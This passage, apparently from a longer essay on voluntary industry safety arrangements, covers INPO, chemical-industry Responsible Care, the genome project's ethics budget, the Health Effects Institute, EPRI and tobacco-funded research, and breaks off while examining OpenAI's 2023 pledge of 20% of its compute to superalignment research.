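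Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on more than a hundred interviews, explains INPO by utilities' shared exposure to one another's accidents. Another bad accident anywhere might turn the public and the government against every plant, so a well-run utility had reason to worry about a badly run one. Suppose better training at one plant costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. If an accident would cost the owner $5 billion, the training saves the owner only $5 million on average, so the owner won't pay for it. But if the accident would also cost other utilities $45 billion by forcing their plants to close, the training is worth $45 million to them. They would gain by pressing the owner to pay for it, or even by paying for it themselves.

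Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, puts more weight on the Price-Anderson Act. This federal law makes plant owners help pay for the damages from another owner's accident when they exceed that owner's insurance, an arrangement he calls a "suicide pact". In 1979, though, the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so fear that the whole industry would close was probably the stronger motive.

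Utilities also had less to lose from cooperating than most companies do. They were mostly regional monopolies at the time, so a utility that taught another how to run a reactor did not lose customers to it. Some now compete, but INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that they have kept sharing safety information. It also states that every company that runs or builds a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since the organization began.

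### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of 15 to 20 people watches the staff at work, tests control-room crews on a simulator and examines maintenance, radiation protection and training. Many of the inspectors come from other utilities, which lent more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. These inspectors give INPO current expertise and take ideas back to their own utilities. INPO writes its standards with the industry's help and often sets them above the legal minimum. A conflict with a union contract, for example, does not excuse a utility from meeting a standard.

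At the end of the visit, the team briefs the utility's chief executive and gives the plant a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The team also shares impressions that it leaves out of the written report, hoping the company will deal with problems before they affect the plant's performance.

INPO keeps the reports confidential, but a chief executive cannot keep a bad rating entirely private. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a mandatory meeting at which the heads of poorly rated plants answer to their peers. This may be more embarrassing than a letter from a regulator. The other executives know enough about nuclear plants to recognise a weak excuse, and they have their own companies to protect.

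A poor rating may also cost a plant's owner money before any accident happens. Most owners insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they own jointly, and they have told INPO to let NEIL read its reports. Slides published by CSIS, a research organisation in Washington, list insurance among the things a rating affects.

If a company still does not improve, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make the plant very hard to insure. As of 2007, it had never done this. According to the CSIS slides, some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more power.

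INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them or fine their owners. INPO does not routinely give the NRC its reports on individual plants, though it encourages utilities to let NRC staff read them on site. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a utility to report, it must make sure that someone reports it. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a member, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The NRC ordered a shutdown in one case, presumably the one at Peach Bottom.

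### Peach Bottom, 1987

INPO knew that the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was in poor condition. Its inspectors recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, and found workers reading unauthorised material on duty. Zack Pate, INPO's president, warned the company that careless radiation control might spread contamination beyond the site. In a letter quoted by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, he predicted that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

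In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, and on March 31 it ordered the company to shut both reactors. Three Mile Island Alert reports that operators had also played video games and fought with rubber bands and paper balls. The group suggests that management had been preoccupied with building and starting another plant, Limerick.

The shutdown alone did not change the company's leadership. When INPO visited that October, it found little sign that senior managers had accepted responsibility. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Early in 1988, after INPO took its criticism to the board, the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989 under new management.

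INPO had diagnosed the problem but could not get the company to fix it while the plant was running and earning money. It gained influence after the NRC closed the plant, because the company then needed to convince outsiders that it had changed. INPO helped force out the executives who had tolerated the problem, which the NRC's order had not done. It never suspended the company's membership. Suspension might have closed the plant by making it uninsurable, and a penalty that severe is hard to threaten over dirty equipment or bored operators.

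INPO failed again after Peach Bottom, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid, leaving a steel liner less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting the plant for years while the hole grew. INPO calls the incident a defining moment for the industry and attributes it partly to a poor safety culture. It later checked that every plant had acted on the lessons.

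### Responsible Care and its "velvet glove"

Chemical companies also depended on one another's behaviour. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's polls found that most people did not distinguish between companies, so accidents at careless manufacturers hurt careful ones too. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

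The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, worker safety, emergency planning and dealings with suppliers and customers. They specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but set no minimum amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

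Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. At first only a hired consultant saw the figures for individual companies, according to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002). One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had reasons to be gentle, since antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another and a trade association needs its members' dues.

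The association became somewhat stricter over time. In 1996 its board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and began showing the names of lagging companies to a board committee, whose members urged those companies to do more. In 2000 the board decided to rank companies from 1 to 191 on some parts of the codes and circulate the list among members. The association says it never expelled anyone, although Nash reports that some companies may have resigned under pressure.

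Canada's Responsible Care programme was stricter than many of the national versions that followed it, according to the study *Voluntary Codes*. In many countries, a company can belong to the chemical association without joining Responsible Care. Results from the American programme therefore may not apply elsewhere.

### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

A code without checks can attract the wrong members, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose a safety label is worth $1 million a year to any chemical company because it reassures neighbours and helps in lawsuits. Meeting the code would cost a clean company $500,000 and a dirty one $3 million. If an inspector expels companies that fall short, only the clean company joins. If nobody checks, the dirty company can do the paperwork for $100,000 and keep the label. In practice, dirty companies also have more to gain from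 the label because they are more likely to need protection from criticism.

Free-riding is a related problem. A company can benefit from the industry's shared reputation without joining the code, or it can join and leave the expensive work to others. The same problem discourages AI labs from paying for safety research that their rivals can use.

King and Lenox tested for both problems using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care, and by 1996, 160 did. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

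King and Lenox weighted each chemical released by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in each part of the industry each year. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus the expected amount. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the average changed from one year to the next.

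Members were dirtier than comparable non-members, as adverse selection would predict. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so some probably joined because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. More importantly, members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models, they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

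Total toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

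In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They wanted to separate the effect of the Responsible Care code from the effect of the kind of company that joined it. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

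Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about three and a half years of reductions. Companies may have felt less pressure to clean up once they had the programme's label.

This estimate is reliable only if the New Jersey plant did not affect the Louisiana plant in other ways. The code would look better than it was if the company learned cleaner methods in New Jersey and used them in Louisiana, and worse if it moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana to escape the pressure. In an earlier version of the paper, with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average change in pollution per employee in most tests and an increase of 7–9% in a few. The finding that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore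 more secure than the exact size of the increase.

### The accidents that Responsible Care may have prevented

Pollution is an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant with very low emissions can still have an explosion. Responsible Care began in response to an accident, and several of its codes dealt with preventing or preparing for accidents.

The same two economists therefore studied accidents, with far more favourable results. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their main estimate is that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would avoid $180 million in losses a year.

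The two estimates differ widely. The higher one assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution affects accidents only by pushing companies to join the programme. That is doubtful, because a company under scrutiny for its emissions may become more careful about everything. The lower estimate is probably safer to use, and it still favours the programme.

A code without penalties might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and stops production, so managers have their own reasons to copy a good safety practice when they hear of one. Routine emissions, however, mostly harm people outside the company. INPO had a similar advantage in nuclear power, because a reactor that breaks down less often is usually safer and more profitable.

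### Outside certification

By 2002 the association had accepted that self-assessment lacked credibility. Asked about Lenox's findings that year, the association's spokesman told a student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Mandatory certification of the wider programme began in 2005. Accredited auditing firms visited each company's headquarters and some of its plants. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years.

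Certification seems to have made little difference. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, and found no discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. These results do not rule out a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare.

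The independent auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but the certificate required no particular level of emissions, according to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues (2013). An auditor could therefore confirm that a plan existed without learning whether it worked. The White House accord on AI has a similar gap, since it requires outside audits but sets no common method of testing. In the chemical industry, certification may also have added little to what companies already had to do, because government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

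Andrew King had expected more from the change. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have prompted the reforms, but the later studies give little reason to think the program achieved that promise.

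The association of chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, went further than the manufacturers by requiring on-site audits by an outside firm and expelling nine companies that refused them. Nash attributes this strictness to the distributors' customers and suppliers. Responsible Care obliged manufacturers to check on their distributors, and the distributors preferred one respected audit to a separate inspection by every manufacturer. For distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals, a group of 18 manufacturers paid for a more demanding review, which covered how workers actually unloaded a truck as well as the written procedure. A distributor that did badly could lose business, a penalty that a trade association cannot easily impose on its own members. Nash knew of no study that had measured whether the stricter code reduced harm.

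### Separating INPO's effect from the regulator's

Nuclear plants improved after 1979. In the early 1980s, a typical American plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

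INPO published these figures itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement it caused. The NRC also changed its approach after Three Mile Island, and utilities gained experience and replaced faulty equipment. Researchers could compare members with non-members in chemicals, but not in nuclear power, because every nuclear utility joined INPO. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether plants improved after a bad rating or whether ratings fell before accidents.

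Even people in the industry divide the credit. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the industry's lobbying group, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works at INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

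Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because of it. But *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, accuses the NRC of giving in to the industry. It quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency "did not have to buckle to industry pressure". If the NRC was that weak, INPO deserves more of the credit. However, the NRC closed Peach Bottom in 1987, and other plant owners would have remembered that even if the agency was lenient on ordinary matters.

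The balance between INPO and the NRC may be changing. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that TerraPower joined in July 2026. NRC staff have also proposed changes to reactor inspections, partly to carry out a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". They say the changes would let inspectors concentrate on the most serious risks. If inspections become lighter and plants keep performing well, INPO will have a stronger claim to the credit. But if INPO's influence depended on fear of the NRC, plants may start to ignore its advice, as Philadelphia Electric did. The public would find that hard to notice because INPO's ratings are confidential.

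## Safety research paid for by a fixed share or levy before AI

The utilities that founded INPO in 1979 already shared a research organisation, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which they had created earlier in the decade while the US Senate was considering a tax on electricity to pay for similar research. EPRI was an early example of setting aside money for work that utilities tended to neglect. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute and later proposals for a fixed share of AI spending follow the same idea, which geneticists, carmakers and cigarette companies had also tried. Their results depended more on who chose the research and whether it could embarrass its funders than on the amount of money.

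### The Human Genome Project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to map and sequence human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, led NIH's part of it. He announced at a 1988 press conference, in answer to a reporter's question, that some of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. Many people feared that insurers and employers would turn away anyone with a bad genetic test result, and eugenics was recent enough to make the fear reasonable.

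The programme was called ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications". Watson picked its original share, 3% of the budget of NIH's genome centre, which rose to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other federal partner, contributed 3% of its own genome budget after Senator Al Gore asked at a hearing why it had reserved nothing. According to Hanna (1995), Watson warned the department that if it did not pay for ethics, "Congress will chop your head off". In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on the ethical and legal issues.

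Funding for ELSI research was set at 5% of the research budget, so it rose with that budget and nobody had to argue for the increases. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts NIH's ELSI spending at $1.57 million in fiscal 1990 and about $22 million in 2020. By the end of fiscal 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million in total and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. Annual spending was $23.53 million in 2023, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), a fact sheet from NHGRI, the institute that the NIH centre became.

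The percentage hardly changed. Watson suggested that it might reach 10% by 1996, but from 2018 to 2021 it stayed between 5.1% and 5.4%, close to the legal minimum. The institute also calculates the share only on its extramural budget, the money it gives to outside researchers, which excludes spending on its own laboratories.

NIH awarded most of the money through its usual process for research grants. Scholars proposed projects, and panels that included ethicists, lawyers and geneticists scored the proposals. A separate working group, which had seven members in its early years, advised on priorities and could set up task forces on particular problems.

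This worked well for producing scholarship but was slow to influence decisions. In 1990, for example, the working group wanted studies of how doctors should offer a new test for carriers of cystic fibrosis. Eight institutions received a total of $1 million in late 1991 and began work in 1992. That August, Congress's technology office published a report on the same subject, and by early 1993 large improvements in the test's price and accuracy had resolved much of the debate. The working group moved faster in 1991, when it asked the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law for three changes to its disability rules, but the agency adopted none of them.

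Hanna thought the programme's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to policymakers. A House committee reached much the same conclusion in 1992 and recommended a separate advisory commission, paid for with some of the ELSI money. Congress could have had both the programme and a commission, since the commission could have used the scholars' findings.

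Dolan and colleagues, reviewing thirty years of results, are more favourable. They credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court ruling against gene patents. They also list better consent forms and rules for sharing genetic data. Their article comes partly from a centre that the programme funds, and it's hard to know what Congress or the court would have done without the research. Still, the influence is fairly easy to trace in one of their examples. A task force of the working group made recommendations on genetics and insurance, which went into President Clinton's health care bill. The bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped insurers from treating a healthy person's genetic risk as an existing illness.

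So some of the best evidence that ELSI affected policy concerns its working group rather than its grants. In early 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy had limits because "it is not a free-standing commission". He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy ordered an outside review, which recommended replacing the group with a committee to coordinate grants and moving policy advice to a higher level of government. The other members resigned, and by 1997 the group had ceased to exist, though ELSI kept its 5% share of funding.

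The programme had rarely examined the genome project itself. Hanna found only one early grant, for $100,000, that dealt directly with the project's effect on how science was done. The working group also left gene patents to others, although a dispute over them later contributed to Watson's resignation. Andrews, a critic, recalled hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", but colleagues who worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the research. He could easily have believed in it and also valued the protection it gave the project. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* reports that he said of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked".

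### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle manufacturers test whether their emissions harmed people's health. The manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already distrusted each other, and the Health Effects Institute's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided to pay for research together through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which opened in 1980.

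The EPA normally provides half of HEI's money, and vehicle and engine makers provide the other half. *Producing Credible Science for Decisions* (Greenbaum 2012), congressional testimony by HEI's president, explains how the institute keeps its funders from influencing the findings. Both sides must accept the board's members, and no current employee of a sponsor can serve on the board. A Research Committee runs open competitions and oversees the studies. A second group of scientists, the Review Committee, has no part in a study until the results arrive. It then examines them with at least two statisticians and writes a commentary that HEI publishes with the study. HEI publishes every result, including failures to find an effect, and takes no position on what the government should do.

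The sponsors do influence what HEI studies, because it consults them on the five-year plan that its research competitions follow. A carmaker can argue for more research on tyre dust and less on diesel exhaust, but it can't choose the scientists or suppress their findings.

The arrangement faced its hardest test in 1997, when the EPA set new limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across. The EPA relied partly on two studies. The Six Cities study, published in 1993 by Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues, followed 8,111 adults in the Midwest and Northeast for 14 to 16 years. It found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults, found a difference of 17%.

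Critics objected that the researchers might not have properly accounted for smoking, inactivity or other differences between cities, and wanted to see the data. When Dockery went to testify in Congress, people in white coats held signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" They worked for an industry-backed group, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012). But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. In April 1997 James Ware, the school's dean for academic affairs, asked HEI to reanalyse the study, offering it full access to the data, and the American Cancer Society later did the same.

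The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how HEI set up the reanalysis. HEI appointed a panel of nine experts, none of whom had worked on either study. Thirteen teams applied. The panel checked the leading candidates for close ties to the original researchers, for work meant to support one side in the dispute over the limits, and for authorship of the EPA's scientific review. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The original researchers supplied data and answered questions but did none of the new analysis. The team worked on a secure computer system and agreed to return or dispose of the original data afterwards.

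In the first of the work's two parts, auditors checked a sample of the original records, and the team repeated the calculations with the same data and methods. The auditors found a few coding errors and some wrongly excluded participants, but correcting these made no material difference. The team got a relative risk of 1.28 (a death rate 28% higher) for the Six Cities study, against the original 1.26, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, against 1.17. The studies covered different ranges of pollution, 18.6 and 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre respectively. If risk rises by a constant proportion with each extra microgram, the original figures amount to increases of about 13% and 7% for every 10 micrograms. Both studies found that fine particles are associated with more deaths, but the increase in the Six Cities study is about twice as large.

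Second, the team tried other explanations. It added personal details that the original researchers had collected but not used, such as physical activity and marital status, and features of each city, such as income and the number of hospital beds. Most of this changed little. A few tests did weaken the association:

- Adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, reduced the estimated effect of fine particles.
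- So did allowing for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates.
- In the Six Cities data, the association fell substantially when the team accounted for the decline in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant.

The association was also stronger among people who had not finished high school. The reanalysis confirmed that the original work was sound, but left more doubt about how much of the harm came from fine particles rather than other pollutants in the same air.

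HEI's answer was likely to displease one of its two sets of funders either way. Failing to reproduce the results would have embarrassed the EPA, which had just based a national rule on them, while confirming them weakened the industry's case against the rule. Neither side could easily claim that the other had bought the answer. This advantage comes from having funders with opposed interests, so an institute funded entirely by carmakers would lack it even if it copied HEI's committees.

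HEI is small, and its funding is not guaranteed. In 1986, GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a review by Congress's auditors, counted 49 projects with an estimated cost of $15 million. The EPA gave the institute $25 million for 2015–2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Its award for September 2025 to August 2030 is $15 million, according to a grant record copied by HigherGov, which is 40% less before inflation. If the manufacturers only match what the EPA gives, the core budget will also shrink by 40%.

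### The Electric Power Research Institute

American utilities traditionally left research to their equipment suppliers. People had been proposing a joint research organisation since 1954, and in 1963 the head of the Federal Power Commission urged the industry to start one. Utilities responded with a modest programme, which was spending $7–10 million a year by the early 1970s. A study for that programme estimated that the industry needed $30 billion of research over three decades, or $1 billion a year, some of which might come from the government.

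By that time the industry was under pressure from Congress. A huge blackout in the Northeast in 1965 had drawn public criticism, and Senators Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings proposed a federal agency to do the research, funded by a tax on each kilowatt-hour of electricity. According to EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978), Shearon Harris, who headed the utilities' trade association, asked Magnuson's committee in March 1972 for a year to set up a private institute instead. He promised that if the industry failed, he would return to Washington and support the tax. He then told the utilities' chief executives that they had a year.

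EPRI started on January 1, 1973, with one employee, its president Chauncey Starr. Within five years it had a staff of nearly 420, a budget of more than $220 million and over 900 projects. This account comes from EPRI's own magazine, which gives the threat of legislation much of the credit. That explanation is more credible because it does not flatter the industry, and the timing also supports it. After eighteen years of argument the industry had only the modest programme, but once the Senate set a deadline it created an institute with more than twenty times that programme's budget. Utilities also had other reasons to act, since their older technology was reaching its limits and manufacturers would not make investments that might take thirty years to pay off.

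The tax would have been compulsory, whereas contributions to EPRI were voluntary. With a tax of a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, for instance, a utility that sold 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year would have owed $1 million. Utilities that contributed to EPRI could expect to recover much of the cost from customers, because the national association of state regulators had passed a resolution in 1971 that supported the plan and prepared the way for rates to cover it. A manufacturer in a competitive market would have found it much harder to pass on the cost.

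Even so, some utilities did not pay. EPRI (1981) reported 650 sponsors with about 70% of the country's generating capacity, and a budget of $270 million for 1982. If the owners of the other 30% had paid at the same average rate, EPRI would have had about $115 million more. They had little reason to contribute, since EPRI gave its technical information to anyone who asked.

EPRI's sponsors also had a large say in what it studied. About 450 industry representatives regularly reviewed its programmes. An advisory council of 25 people, including seven state utility regulators, could comment on the programmes but not make decisions. Harris noticed from the beginning that executives asked how soon they would have something to show their customers. EPRI had planned to concentrate on long-term research, but by 1981 it had shifted heavily toward nearer-term problems.

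Much of EPRI's work was on better ways to make and deliver electricity, but it also managed research on reactor safety and cracked pipes, and it studied acid rain, which power stations helped to cause. Findings on any of these last three subjects could be awkward for a utility. But EPRI had a policy of not studying the industry's finances, management or institutions, so it could not investigate whether a company's executives were fit to run a plant, the kind of question INPO later raised at Peach Bottom.

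### The tobacco industry's research council

In January 1954, cigarette companies announced in newspapers across the United States that they would support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". Scientists had recently published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and the companies' chief executives had asked John W. Hill, who headed a large public relations firm, for help. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill advised them to pay for science instead of avoiding it, because research could be used to create doubt. The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research.

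According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, sugar companies had already set up their own foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported their position, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

An advisory board of outside scientists awarded the tobacco council's grants, and many recipients did competent work on the biology of cancer and published it in good journals. But much of this work had little to do with whether cigarettes caused cancer. Even an honest study of inherited cancer in mice, for example, could help the companies, which could cite it as evidence that scientists were still looking for the cause. The industry's lawyers also selected "special projects", some of them meant to supply research and witnesses for its defence in court.

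The companies' own documents eventually exposed this. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, ruling in a federal racketeering case, found that cigarette makers had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, and that the council had been part of the scheme. The 1998 settlement between the companies and the states had already dissolved the council and two related organisations, and Kessler barred the companies from recreating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

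Companies founded both EPRI and the tobacco council partly to keep outsiders from acting, so a defensive motive does not by itself make research worthless. Utilities wanted accurate findings because they lost money if EPRI's researchers were wrong about a turbine, while cigarette companies stood to lose their business if researchers were right about cancer. Tobacco companies also used other voluntary measures defensively. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that they knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, and promoted them anyway to avoid binding rules.

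### Size, permanence and independence

People often judge an earmark by its percentage, which measures the money against the payer's budget rather than the problem. ELSI would have received 5% whether the ethical questions raised by genetics were easy or hard. HEI gets an average of $3 million a year from the EPA under the current award, a small fraction of what ELSI receives. A modest budget can settle an important dispute if the question is specific and the right people have access to the data.

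These funding arrangements differ in how easily they can be ended. Congress would have to change the law to end ELSI's share. The EPA can cut its support for HEI whenever an award expires, and a utility could stop contributing to EPRI at any time. Researchers who need a decade to answer a question have good reason to want guaranteed funding. But the tobacco council lasted 44 years, and its longevity did harm because tobacco sales continued while the link to cancer seemed unsettled.

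Independence is harder to measure because it depends on who chooses the questions, who selects the researchers, and who decides whether to publish. HEI's sponsors have a say only in the questions, but even that can give a funder considerable influence. The tobacco companies, for example, could let many of their grant recipients report whatever they found, provided that few of them studied cigarettes.

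A law or contract can easily set the amount of funding and how long it lasts. Protecting people who may criticise the funder takes more detailed rules about who appoints them, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. ELSI had a guaranteed share of the budget in 1996, but its working group had no such protection when it fell out with the director.

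## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

Whereas Congress wrote the genome project's ethics share into law, OpenAI made its pledge in a blog post in July 2023, promising 20% of its compute to research on controlling AI systems far smarter than people. The researchers who expected to use that compute had to ask executives for chips, and within ten months OpenAI had dissolved their team. People close to the team say it got a small fraction of what OpenAI had promised, while OpenAI says it is keeping its promise. Both may be right, because the pledge could be read as anything from 20% of the company's compute over four years to less than 1% of it.

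### The announcement

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment methods at the time relied on people to judge what a model did, and OpenAI expected these methods to fail once models became much smarter than the people judging them. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

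The researchers planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to expand that work. They also planned to train some misaligned models deliberately to see whether their tests would detect the misalignment. Leike was pleased with the allocation and wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

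The announcement contains two versions of the pledge. Near the top, OpenAI says it is starting the Superalignment team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, calls the new team its "chief basic research bet", and says it expects many teams to contribute. The first version suggests that the compute was for the Superalignment team, and the second that several teams would share it.

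In both versions, the purpose is to align superintelligence. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation.

News reports differed from the start on the size of the pledge. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was giving 20% of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post put it at 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

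### How much compute is 20%?

The answer depends on how quickly OpenAI's computing capacity grows. Suppose, for illustration, that its fleet of chips is 100 units in July 2023 and triples every year. One unit running for a year supplies one unit-year of compute, so over four years the fleet supplies 4,000 unit-years. The table shows how much of this would go to alignment under three readings of the pledge.

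| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 | 100% |
| A fifth of the whole fleet each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet in total, at 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading, researchers would get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. That reading also fits least well with the words "secured to date", which seem to exclude chips OpenAI acquired later. But someone who heard only "20% of compute" would naturally have understood the pledge that way.

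Tripling each year is a reasonable assumption for the first years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Gigawatts measure the electricity that the chips draw, so they understate growth in compute if newer chips do more work per watt. With slower growth, the 2023 fleet would make up more of the total. If the fleet only doubled each year, using a fifth of the 2023 fleet throughout the four years would come to about 5% of all compute over that period, and using 5% of it each year would come to 1.3%.

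The word "secured" is also ambiguous. Friar explains that a company has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, so by July 2023 OpenAI may already have secured chips that it would not receive until 2025. If its contracts guaranteed 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, and 300 in each of the last two, a fifth of the total would be 180 unit-years. OpenAI did not say whether future deliveries counted, or how much compute it had secured.

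### Ten months of refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, draws on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This rules out a simple misunderstanding in which the researchers expected a share of all future chips and OpenAI meant only the existing ones.

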